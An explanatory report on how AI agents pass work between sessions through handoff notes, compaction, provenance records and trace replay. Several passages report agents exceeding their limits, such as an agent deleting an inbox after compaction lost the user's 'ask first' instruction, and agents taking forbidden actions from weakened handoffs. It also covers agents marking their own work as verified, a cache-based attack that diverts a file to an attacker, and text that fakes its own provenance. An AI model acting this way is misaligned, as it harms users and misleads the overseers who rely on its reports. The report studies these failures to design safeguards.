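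Layouts and starting values change from life to life, so an agent can't copy an earlier solution and has to learn the rules. Liu also had a designer's note for each world that stated all its rules in at most 300 characters. Every model averaged at least 4.6 out of 5 with that note, and none averaged more than 2.2 with no information. This shows that 300 characters were enough to state the rules and that the models could use them.

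In the basic chain, called Relay, each agent plays one life and then writes a note of up to 300 characters for the next agent. Liu compared Relay with three other arrangements, using the same situations in the same order for all four. The scores below are GPT-6.1-sol's averages over lives five to eight, on the ten worlds where Relay lowered its score the most.

| Arrangement | What each player receives | What the note's writer can read | Score |
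|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The latest note | The previous note and its own life | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay | The latest note | The previous note and the records of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| Record relay | The records of all earlier lives | (no note) | 4.29 |
| Memory | Its own history, as one agent plays all eight lives | (no note) | 4.24 |

Each row differs from the next in one respect, so the differences split the total loss of 2.59 points (4.24 − 1.65) into three parts:

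- **Changing the agent** cost nothing measurable (4.24 − 4.29 = −0.05). A new agent with the full record did as well as the one that had lived through it.
- **Compressing once** cost 0.82 points (4.29 − 3.47). This is the price of fitting the whole record into 300 characters.
- **Compressing repeatedly** cost 1.82 points (3.47 − 1.65). This is the price of writing each note from the previous note instead of from the record.

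Writing from the full record recovered 70% of GPT-6.1-sol's loss without lengthening the note. The figure was 82% for GPT-6-astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6-terra, because that model also summarized a full record less well. For each model, Liu chose the ten worlds where the loss was largest, which tends to exaggerate the recovery. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1-sol regained 0.39 of the 0.64 points it lost, or about 61%.

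Better instructions for writing the note did not substitute for the record. On its ten hardest worlds, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.65 when simply asked for a note, 1.98 when told to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when told to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. With notes of 1,500 characters, it scored 3.83 on the plain request and 3.49 when asked to mark what it had verified and record what it could not explain. Longer notes did help, probably because they have room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

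Liu's explanation is that a writer passes on what it has already worked out. An agent that sees a lamp blink once may have no reason to mention it, because the observation would reveal a rule only when combined with others from different lives. By the time a later agent has those other observations, the unrecorded one is lost. The results fit this explanation. GPT-6.1-sol lost almost nothing on the 13 worlds it could solve within two lives, but 1.01 points on those it solved after the fourth life or never.

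GPT-6.1-sol repeated errors from earlier notes more often than it corrected them. When a note stated a fact correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time. When a note stated a fact wrongly, the next one repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. Wrong statements were rare, at about 6% of the facts in late notes.

In Relay, each of the six models Liu tested lost between 19 and 48% of what it gained from its own full history, measured across all the worlds. Liu does not claim that losses of this size carry over to real work. A coding agent usually inherits a written task and working files as well as a note, so it has more to reconstruct from. The closest real parallel is probably a long investigation, such as a search for an intermittent bug, in which early observations make sense only later.

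### Requirements that turn into remarks

A note can mention a problem and still lose the instruction that followed from it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer finds that an agent must not send a summary to a vendor until the security team approves it. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

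The study ran 1,296 episodes of this kind, using six model configurations and invented office tasks. In each, a first model call correctly identified a blocker, a condition that forbids an action until somebody resolves it. A second call wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. The study varied how the second call presented the blocker, then measured how often the handoff failed to convey that the blocker forbade the action and how often the third call chose that action.

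| Form of handoff | Blocker lost its force | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compression that keeps the fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Plan placed ahead of the blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated descriptions of the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compression over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

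These rates don't measure how often ordinary handoffs weaken a requirement, because the researchers deliberately created the framings. They also told the acting model to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats alone, which made its choice unusually sensitive to wording.

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields: that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. When they inserted all four into 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, executors recognized the blocker in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The explicit stop label mattered most. When the researchers inserted everything except that label, executors recognized the blocker in 40.6% of runs and still took the forbidden action in 7.0%.

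Another repair left the handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check for visible authorization before acting. This reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, although the blocker still had no force in 95.3% of the handoffs. Because the check protects only one decision, a later session that inherits the same note without the check faces the original risk.

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss with private information. Models summarized office scenarios that contained facts the next agent needed and limits on sharing them, such as "for the coordinator only". Under a 25-word cap, the summaries entirely dropped between 25 and 39% of the limits but none of those facts.

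The wording of a limit on sharing information strongly affected whether it worked. GPT-5-mini revealed the protected information in 44 of 48 outputs when the handoff contained no limit, in 35 when it contained "use discretion", and in 2 when it explicitly marked the information as confidential. A fixed field listing who could see each fact made the rule harder to misread and reduced the leaks to zero, but it couldn't correct a rule that the predecessor had recorded wrongly. When the researchers reversed the permissions, the model leaked in 44 of 48 outputs again.

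### Instructions that compaction drops

Compaction can also drop a user's instructions. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to ask first. The setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

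Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterward, when a scripted user message told it to carry on, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction. When the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

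The researchers then built a larger test, ConPACT, for side constraints, their term for instructions that limit how an agent does its job and stay in force as it continues. They inserted constraints into long histories, most of them about 100,000 tokens, and checked which ones survived compaction. On average, 17% did. Two methods that shorten text without using a language model to summarize it kept almost none of the constraints, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the conditions.

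Some of these histories were made by joining separate conversations, which may have made a lone instruction easier to overlook. But the problem also appeared with 126 constraints that people wrote in real GitHub issues, of which no method kept more than 28.6%.

Constraints survived more often in shorter histories, and usually more often when they appeared near the end of the history. Emphasis helped somewhat. With one compactor, retention rose from 9.1% to 24.1% when the user called the constraint important and said it applied for the rest of the session. A separate list worked much better. A small model read only the user's messages, copied out any constraints and attached them to the summary. This method kept more than 90% of constraints in all three test scenarios, and agents with the list chose the permitted option in 93 to 96% of test questions.

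The easiest protection for a harness designer to add is therefore to keep binding instructions out of the summary. Software can copy them word for word into each new session until someone with the authority to withdraw them does so.

### Plans that the summarizer made up

Summaries also add material. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries that OpenClaw's compaction prompt produced during simulated app tasks. The prompt's instructions cover decisions and remaining work as well as facts. Min and Chen used a judging model to check whether each of the 26,881 entries had a source in the agent's tool output or the previous summary. Almost all the exact identifiers had one, but 67.7% of the open to-do items did not.

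A to-do item without a source may still be right, since any plan goes beyond what the tools returned. The judge was also strict, so Min and Chen treat the figure as an upper bound. But the agent that continues the work may treat a guess as settled. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded this as an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes.

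Min and Chen traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in a summary, and the tool outputs supported only 4 of those entries. They then had software delete unsupported entries at each compaction. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9%, depending on the model and benchmark.

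Deleting unsourced statements could also remove a user's instructions. The method counts only tool outputs and the previous summary as sources, and it relies on the harness to preserve the user's original request separately. If a user adds a constraint halfway through a longer session, the filter could remove it for lack of a source unless the harness also kept that message.

### Keeping the record after the summary

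One remedy for all these losses is to keep the full record after summarizing it. A later writer can then find an observation that seemed unimportant at the time, recover a user's exact words, or check whether a to-do item has any basis in the record. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compaction, calls schemes that archive the raw trace reversible and those that overwrite it with a summary irreversible. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends storing every permitted trace from the first run in cheap storage that nobody can alter, and labeling every summary as derived from those traces.

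The record is long, however. In *Handoff Debt*, researchers interrupted single coding tasks partway through. The first prompt with a raw trace had a median of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note, and the longest had 471,000.

Yibo Liu argues that keeping the record outside the working context "costs storage, not context". That is true for the agent that continues the work, which still receives a short note, but whoever writes the note has to read a record that grows with each session. Suppose eight sessions each leave a trace of 80,000 characters. The eight writers read 640,000 characters in total if each reads only its own session's trace, and 2.88 million if each reads everything so far. A harness can reduce the reading by letting the writer search the record, though a search is likely to miss an observation that nobody yet knows to look for.

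A trace may contain customer data that a company must eventually delete. Jarmak advises testing retention limits and deletion as part of the system's design. When the company deletes a trace, it must also find and remove anything copied from it into summaries.

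## Provenance records: tracing a claim to its source

A provenance record links a claim or file to the sources and steps that produced it. Even when a harness keeps the full trace, a successor that doubts one line of a note has to find the few steps behind it, and the record shortens that search. For example, the successor can go directly from the claim "the payment vendor allows 100 requests a second" to the page or message that the number came from.

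### The graph behind one claim

The standard vocabulary comes from PROV, a model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013 for describing the origins of data and documents. It has three basic terms. An entity is a thing such as a file, a web page or a sentence. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as fetching a page. An agent is a person, company, program or anything else that bears responsibility, so the term is broader than "AI agent". Activities use some entities and generate others, and one entity can derive from another.

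Claim (c) in the migration note has no recorded source. If the predecessor had read the limit on the vendor's website and the harness had recorded this, the graph would contain these links:

- The vendor (an agent) is responsible for its page on usage limits (an entity).
- The predecessor (an agent) fetched the page (an activity). The fetch used the live page and generated a saved copy (an entity).
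- The predecessor wrote the note (an activity). The writing used the saved copy and generated the statement "the vendor allows 100 requests a second" (an entity).
- That statement therefore derives from the saved copy.

The saved copy shows what the predecessor read. The vendor may change its limits, so the live page, which shows the current ones, is a separate entity.

The rest of claim (c), "so keep batches small", has no source in this graph. The gap is visible only if the harness records the limit and the advice as separate entities. If it records the whole line as one entity, the link to the vendor's page appears to cover both.

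A derivation link also doesn't show that the predecessor copied the number correctly. If the page gives a limit of 100 requests a minute and the predecessor wrote down a different number, its statement is false but still derives from the page.

### Steps, inputs and support

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do and what their claims are based on. It distinguishes three levels of detail, which the table applies to claim (c).

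| Level | What it might show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of steps | The session fetched the vendor's page, read a forum thread and later wrote the note | Which of the two the number came from |
| Graph of inputs and outputs | The saved page was an input when the model wrote the note, but the thread was not | Whether the page supports the number |
| Support for each claim | The page gives a limit of 100 requests a second for this kind of account | Whether the page is right and up to date |

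A harness can automatically record each step and the text it gave the model, but it can't observe which part of that text the model relied on. If the context held 200 tool results when the model wrote the note, an automatic graph would link the note to all 200. To find out which results mattered, an engineer has to remove or change an input and run the step again. Even then, a person or a model has to read both the page and the claim to judge whether the page supports the claim.

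The survey therefore also classifies links by how they came about. The harness produces "instrumented" links as it runs, a person or model works out "inferred" links afterward, and the agent asserts "declared" links, such as a citation in its report. Declared links are the weakest, since an agent can cite a page that doesn't support its claim or that it never used. They are still useful because a successor can open a cited page and look for the number, which is much faster than searching a trace for it.

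More detailed logging doesn't turn one kind of link into another. Recording every token would provide neither a way to rerun steps nor an agreed procedure for judging whether a claim is supported. For an agent whose actions somebody must later audit, Wang and colleagues advise logging whole steps and using the remaining resources to develop both.

### What the survey found missing

Most systems in the survey cover only part of the path from a source to a claim or action. Citation-checking tools link individual claims to evidence, but mostly in documents returned by a search, not in tool results or memories. Security systems often track where the values in a tool call came from without checking whether the evidence supports a claim. All seven memory systems the survey rated at least partially tracked how memories were written and retrieved, but none fully handled conflicting memories or checked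 memories against evidence.

The survey also lists 25 benchmarks and related datasets, none of which tests the whole chain across evidence, tool calls, memory and recovery from errors. Some measures don't exist yet, such as the share of an agent's real steps and links that its trace contains. To count the missing entries, researchers would need a second, exhaustive record of the same run. Accuracy is also hard to score, because two careful people can draw different but defensible graphs of one run. They might disagree, for example, about whether a page that the agent read but didn't need counts as a source.

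Nothing in the survey's collection measures how often someone can start from a claim in an agent's output and trace it through every intermediate step to the right source. The survey may have missed relevant work, because it started from 15 chosen works and followed citations. It also rated the systems without an independent second rater.

### Memories that outrank their source

A harness can record a claim's source correctly and lose it later, when a model merges old records into long-term memory. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of this called authority collapse, in which the memory keeps a claim but drops the limits that its source placed on its use. For example, the memory "The user lives in Seattle" can come from the user's own statement or from a third party's report. Even if the claim is true in both cases, only the user's own statement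 would justify updating their profile.

The researchers built 350 pairs of histories from simulated customer-service tasks. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim and were followed by the same task. In one history the user stated the claim directly, while in the other it came from another source, such as a tool result or an assistant's suggestion, and the user never adopted it. Seven models then turned the histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta.

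In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory implied more authority than its source had. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one version of Mem0's instructions, kept none of the 350 claims that lacked the user's authority, so it could not misstate them.

On average, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims gained authority they shouldn't have had, a much lower rate than "48 of 49" might suggest. But the models left out 74% of the claims entirely, and about two-thirds of those they kept gained such authority. Requiring the models to keep the claim under a basic set of instructions raised the rate from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve who made the claim, how certain they were and whether the user had endorsed it lowered the rate to 9.9%.

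Next, the researchers tested what models did with such memories. They supplied the memory themselves and asked the models to take an action that was permitted only if the user had stated the claim.

| What the model received | Took the action when forbidden | Took the action when permitted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
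| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both the description and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When given only the claim, the models acted about equally often with and without permission. The general warning made them act less often in both cases, so it didn't help them tell the cases apart. Describing the source in words helped a little, and a label stating what the claim could authorize helped far more.

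Those labels were correct because the researchers wrote them. In a further test, a model identified the message behind each memory, and software assigned the label based on the sender's role. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and the number of permitted actions the agent completed barely changed, from 139 to 140. The test covered only one combination of models and a simple policy in which only the user could authorize an action.

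Claim (d), Lindqvist's approval, would need a more detailed policy. If the person running the agent typed "Maria approved deleting the old table", a label attributing the statement to the user would be accurate, but it would show only that the user reported an approval, not that Lindqvist gave one.

Labels also have to survive every later rewrite. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that if a summary of several sources takes the lowest trust level among them, one forum post can make the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim. Tracking each claim's source would suit the migration note, whose four lines each need a different kind of evidence.

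Shah and Kathrotia also measured how much such links help in tracing errors. They planted faults in 120 runs and had software work backward from each failure. The software identified the exact step responsible in 98.3% of the runs with the full record, but in 48.3% without the links between each passage and the passages it came from. They designed the record with these kinds of fault in mind, so real failures may be harder to trace.

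### Text that describes its own origin

Anyone can write "Source: official vendor documentation" on a web page. If a model copies that line into a memory as the source, the provenance record repeats the page's description of itself. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on recorded agent runs in which text could fake its own provenance. Trusting only results tied to calls the agent had really made stopped the forgeries tested.

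Because the harness executes the calls, it can store each result with the identifier of the call that produced it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend attaching the source label at that moment. For claim (c), the harness would record the address it requested and the text that came back. It would keep any statement in that text about its own source as part of the text, not as the source label.

Linking a result to its tool call shows which tool returned it. The result may still be false, either because of an error or because an attacker controls the tool.

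### When "verified" is only another claim

Some provenance records include whether a result was verified as well as where it came from. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the LLM Delegate Protocol for AI agents that delegate work to one another. Each result comes with provenance data. In the paper's example, this data includes the model that produced the result and a confidence score of 0.84, with "self-report" as the method. A "verification" field has "performed" set to true and "status" set to "passed".

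The confidence score has its origin attached, but the verification field doesn't show who did the checking, what they checked or where to find the output. The model that produced the result may have filled in that field itself.

A "verified" field in a provenance record is strong evidence only if whoever fills it in marks correct results as verified much more often than wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, 80% of a model's results are correct, and the model marks 95% of its correct results and 90% of its wrong ones as verified. The mark then raises the chance that a result is correct from 80% to only about 81%. If a separate test program instead passes 95% of the correct results and 10% of the wrong ones, a pass raises that chance to about 97%.

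A verification field written by the producer is best treated as another claim, like the "passes: true" that Anthropic's coding agent set for its own features. The field becomes evidence when the harness or a separate checker writes it after running a check that wrong results usually fail. The successor also needs to know which check was run and on which version of the work. A second model that reads only the producer's summary would be a poor checker because it would inherit any error in the summary.

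A successor session could use self-reported confidence scores to decide what to check first, provided engineers have compared past scores with outcomes and found that they match. Results scored near 0.84, for example, should have been right about 84% of the time. Without that comparison, a score may only make a guess look precise.

Prakash found some sign that unreliable metadata can do harm. In 15 tasks that required combining the opinions of three small models, adding noisy provenance data produced worse answers than providing none. The test was small and another model graded the answers, but the result makes sense. A model that combines several opinions may give more weight to one marked as confident and verified, so incorrect marks can lead it to favor the wrong opinion.

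### Links from commits to sessions

Coding tools already offer one practical kind of provenance by linking a commit to the agent session behind it. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), commits by its Copilot coding agent list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. The commit message now includes an "Agent-Logs-Url" line with a permanent link to the full session logs. GitHub's documentation says the logs show the tools Copilot used to make and validate its changes.

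Entire, the tool that recorded the SWE-chat sessions, adds a 12-character ID to the commit message instead. According to Entire's documentation, the ID leads to a "checkpoint" that stores the available prompts, transcript, tool activity and changed files. Entire explains that a long session can produce several commits and that several sessions can contribute to one, so a successor may have to search much more material than the change itself required. Developers can also attach a session afterward if recording started late, but the link is then correct only if they choose the right session.

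Git AI tracks whether a person or an AI wrote each line. It compares the files before and after each agent edit, labels the changes, and attaches the labels to the commit as a git note, a separate annotation that doesn't change the commit message.

A shared format for such records is at the draft stage. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) specifies how a tool can link a range of lines in a file to the conversation that produced it. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post announcing the company's support for the format, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the other backers. To trace a line, a developer uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that includes the line.

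Tracing a claim to its source works only if the record contains the necessary links, and Cursor's draft specification makes most of them optional. Its smallest valid record shows that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, but omits the commit, the conversation and the model. The draft also doesn't specify where to store records or what to do when a developer rebases, which replaces existing commits with new ones. It explicitly excludes assessing code quality.

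These links could also help with a handoff note if the predecessor commits the note to the repository. A successor that doubts claim (c) could find the commit that added the line and follow its link to the session log. It would then have to search the log for the vendor's page, because the link leads to the whole session. The successor would also need permission to read the log, and it might not think the search is worth the effort.

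## Re-running the work: reproducible tool traces

A provenance link can show a successor which commands are behind a claim, but not whether they would give the same result again. The successor has to repeat some of the work to find out, and how much it repeats determines which errors it can find.

### Four ways to check a recorded result

Suppose the successor doubts claim (a) in the migration note, that all 212 tests pass. It has four options.

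| Check | What the successor does | An error it can expose | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | Finds the test run and reads its output | The output lists three failures that the note leaves out | The tests passed only because of a file that the predecessor never committed |
| Replay | Feeds the recorded outputs back into the script that counted the passes | The outputs add up to 209 passes | One of the recorded outputs was itself wrong |
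| Re-execution | Runs the test command again | The tests fail without the uncommitted file | The test for duplicate orders looks at the wrong table |
| Another route | Searches the new table for order numbers that appear twice | The table contains duplicates that the tests overlooked | The tests and the search share a wrong idea of what a duplicate is |

A verifier can replay a trace to check whether the conclusions follow from the recorded results, or re-execute the commands to check whether the results recur. Replay usually uses fewer resources and carries less risk, because it runs no commands and changes nothing outside the replay.

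An agent's trace records the model's replies as well as the tool results. If the harness feeds both back, the replay tests only the ordinary software between the model and its tools. If it feeds back the tool results but calls the model again, the replay tests whether a model still draws the same conclusion from the same evidence.

Writers use "replay" in different senses. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, uses it to mean running an agent again and comparing the new run with the old one. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a sealed format for agent records, uses it to mean reconstructing a recorded run. That sense is closer to the one used here.

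### Making "212 tests pass" re-runnable

The sentence "All 212 tests pass" doesn't identify the code, the machine or the command. The predecessor can supply these details in five steps.

1. **Fix the code version.** The record should give the commit's identifier, because a branch name such as "main" points to different code tomorrow. It should also confirm that there were no uncommitted changes, which a later session would not receive.
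2. **Fix the environment.** This means the operating system, the language version and the exact version of every library. A container image, which packages all of these together, does most of the job if the record identifies it by its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents do.
3. **Fix the inputs.** The tests may read a sample database, configuration settings, a random seed or the current date. The record should include each one or its hash.
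4. **Record the command, exit code and full output.** Programs return an exit code when they finish, and 0 normally means success. The code can mislead on its own. The command `pytest | tee test.log` runs the tests and saves their output, but by default the shell returns the exit code of `tee`, which can be 0 even when tests fail. Skipped tests don't change the exit code either, so the successor needs the full output to see how many tests ran.
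5. **Run it in a clean copy.** The predecessor should download the recorded commit into an empty directory, install the recorded versions and run the command there. This exposes anything that worked only because of files left over from earlier work.

The resulting record might look like this (the details are invented):

> Claim: all 212 tests pass
> Commit: 7c41e0b, no uncommitted changes
> Environment: container image `orders-test` (hash attached), library versions in `requirements.lock`
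> Inputs: `fixtures/orders.sql` (hash attached), random seed 20, clock fixed at noon UTC on 1 November 2026
> Command: `pytest tests/ -q`, in a new clone with the network off
> Result: exit code 0; 212 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped; output in `logs/tests.txt`
> Cost: 3 minutes, 2 GB of memory

The last line helps the successor decide whether a re-run is worthwhile, and the rest helps explain a re-run that gives a different result. If the successor gets 211 passes from the same commit, environment and inputs, either a test is unreliable or the record is wrong. Without those details, the successor couldn't rule out a newer library, a different database or a colleague's later commit.

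### Why two runs differ

Re-running a command sometimes gives a different result even when the original record was accurate. A test that looks for orders from the past 30 days passes until the sample data is 31 days old. A test that contacts a payment vendor depends on the network and the vendor's current service. Some programs choose random values, and some tests depend on the order in which they run.

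A different software version can also change the result of a re-run. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a re-run of the 26 Lean files behind a website's pages. Under the newest Lean release, two of the files no longer compiled. Eight theorems in the others now relied on an extra standard axiom, although nobody had edited the proofs. The release had changed a fact about whole numbers that Lean looks up automatically.

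A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. If one test in a suite fails at random in 10% of runs and the rest are reliable, the suite has a 90% chance of passing once, about 73% of passing three times in a row, and about 43% of passing eight times in a row. One clean re-run is therefore weak evidence that the suite is stable, and one failure doesn't show that the previous session misreported its result.

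Studies of human programmers' work suggest how much the recorded environment matters. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, tried to re-run 863,878 notebooks from GitHub. A notebook stores code together with the output from its last run. Only 24% ran without an error, and 4% gave the same results as before. Common causes were missing libraries, missing data files and code that the author had not run from top to bottom.

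Re-running has worked much better for software builds, which turn source code into a finished program, under stricter conditions. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from old snapshots of the package collection for Nix, a tool that makes developers declare what each build depends on. More than 99% built again, and between 69% and 91% matched the original bit for bit, depending on the snapshot. Build dates written into the files caused about 15% of the mismatches.

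The two studies don't isolate the effect of better records, since volunteers maintain Nix packages while many notebooks are abandoned experiments. They also show that whether a result counts as reproduced depends on the standard of comparison. A program with a different date inside it fails a bit-for-bit test but may work identically. A successor comparing two test runs should compare each test's name and outcome and ignore the timings, which change every time.

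### Repeating the model's part

Running a test command again usually needs no model. Running the agent again does, and the model may choose different commands.

Language models normally pick each word partly at random. Developers can often reduce this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, though *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some current frontier models don't accept the setting. Even at 0, the output of hosted models varies. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two candidate words are almost tied, this small difference can change which one is picked, and everything after that word may differ. With a fixed seed, a model running locally on one request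 at a time produced exactly the same output each time.

Engineers can remove this variation on a shared server, but doing so often slows the server down. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests. When one of them required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower calculations, and total output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second. *CoRun* (2026) tries to avoid much of this slowdown by controlling how the server groups requests, since the calculations don't need to give the same answer for every batch size.

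How repeatable an agent looks depends on what the researcher compares. Khatchadourian analyzed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks, repeating each case three or eight times per agent. On one task, handling faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases. It used the same set of tools on 56% of cases, and the same tools in the same order on 26%.

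In one case, a trade with a negative price, the agent recorded the decision "quarantine" in all three runs but asked for a human to look at the problem only in the first. On three compliance cases, another model called the same tools in the same order every time but didn't always reach the same decision.

The 84% may be too high because when the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer, it recorded "quarantine", with nothing in the logs to mark it as a default. The models are also old by 2026 standards. Still, a successor that reruns the whole agent and gets the same answer learns little about whether the earlier steps were sound. Re-executing the recorded commands is better because it doesn't depend on the model making the same choices again.

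### Recording a run for replay

To replay a run, a harness needs the original model replies, tool results and any other outside input, because these could differ the next time. It saves them as they arrive. During replay, the harness runs the ordinary code again and returns the saved result whenever the code calls the model or a tool.

The harness also has to detect when the code sends the model a different request. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the harness stores each model reply under a hash of the entire request, including the instructions and tool definitions, so a changed request has no match. A strict mode also identifies steps that depend on something unrecorded. For example, a step that reads the computer's clock passes an ordinary replay but fails a strict one.

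*Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four conditions for a faithful replay:

- the task, code and settings are the same;
- the ordinary code always does the same thing with the same inputs;
- the record includes every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run;
- the harness checks that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the saved answer.

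Even when all four hold, the replay shows only that the recorded run is internally consistent. *Proof of Execution* (2026) cautions that a replay doesn't show that the outside world still resembles the one the agent worked in.

Chawla and Koul (2026) show in *Chronicle* that a full replay can't test whether a tool has been repaired. They recorded six small agents making mistakes. One agent, asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The researchers then repaired the tool at fault in each case. When they replayed every step from the record, the test failed on both the broken and the repaired tool, because the replay returned the old, bad result without running the tool.

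To fix this, Chawla and Koul combined the two methods. They replayed the model's original request but ran the tool and the steps after it live. These tests failed on all six broken tools and passed on all six repaired ones. A successor that inherits a repaired tool could use the same method to check that the repair stops the original mistake, without getting a model to make the mistake again.

Full replay also reproduced every run identically 20 times in a row. However, the runs used simple stand-ins for the models, so this confirms that the mechanism works on short, tidy runs but doesn't test it on a real agent. Recording took only 23 microseconds a step.

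Some developers record agent runs so they can reuse them in later tasks. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) turns recordings into reusable experience and doesn't aim for an exact replay. *Good to Go* (2026) converts one successful run of a routine job into a fixed procedure that fills in current values and needs no further model calls. These recordings save money, but they can't be used to check what happened in the original run because they adapt the old steps to a new situation.

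### Steps that nobody can repeat

A successor can safely re-run a test suite in a clean copy, but not a command that emailed 4,000 customers, charged a card or deleted a table. Before re-executing a trace, it needs to separate the commands that only read or compute from those that change something outside the copy. For commands that change something outside, it can replay the recorded responses or send the commands to a test version of the service.

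Such a step usually can't be undone either. Shah and Kathrotia point out that nobody can roll back a submitted form or a sent message on a live website. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that the rarest kind of rollback was reversing outside effects, such as payments and deletions.

Restoring only part of an agent's state can also make a true claim false. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a deployment file and records `validated=true`. The harness saves that record but not the temporary workspace that contains the file. After a crash, the harness rebuilds the workspace from its original template and restores the record. The resumed agent may then deploy an unvalidated file. Storing the file's hash in the record would let the agent detect that the file is different.

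The model's server can hold leftover state too. To save time, it can cache its calculations on text the model has already processed. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested what happens when an application deletes an abandoned line of work from the transcript but the server keeps the cache. The abandoned text named an attacker as the recipient of a sensitive file. The agent was then told to send the file, and only to an approved recipient.

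The researchers tested seven models, delivering the abandoned text in three ways and with three strengths of wording. In 25 of the 63 combinations, the agent sent the file to the attacker, even though none of the 63 requests contained the attacker's name. Rebuilding the cache from the cleaned transcript eliminated all 25 failures. So did overwriting only the attacker's name in the cached text with neutral words of the same length, which shows that the leftover content caused the failures.

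Two models failed in all nine of their combinations, two failed in some, and three never failed. The problem also requires a session that keeps its cache after the application abandons the work. Servers that reuse a cache only when it matches the exact text of the new request are not affected. Zhang and Yang couldn't tell how commercial providers' hidden caches behave. A successor that starts with a fresh cache avoids the problem.

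The transcript of an affected session, though, is misleading to anyone who checks it afterward. It contains no trace of the attacker, and re-running it from a fresh cache sends the file to the approved recipient. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend that the harness record which server cache was in use at each rollback, or note that the provider doesn't reveal it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

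Re-execution works best on computer-checked proofs. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can run the check again.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They did not need to trust Alpöge or Claude, or know how either had found the argument.

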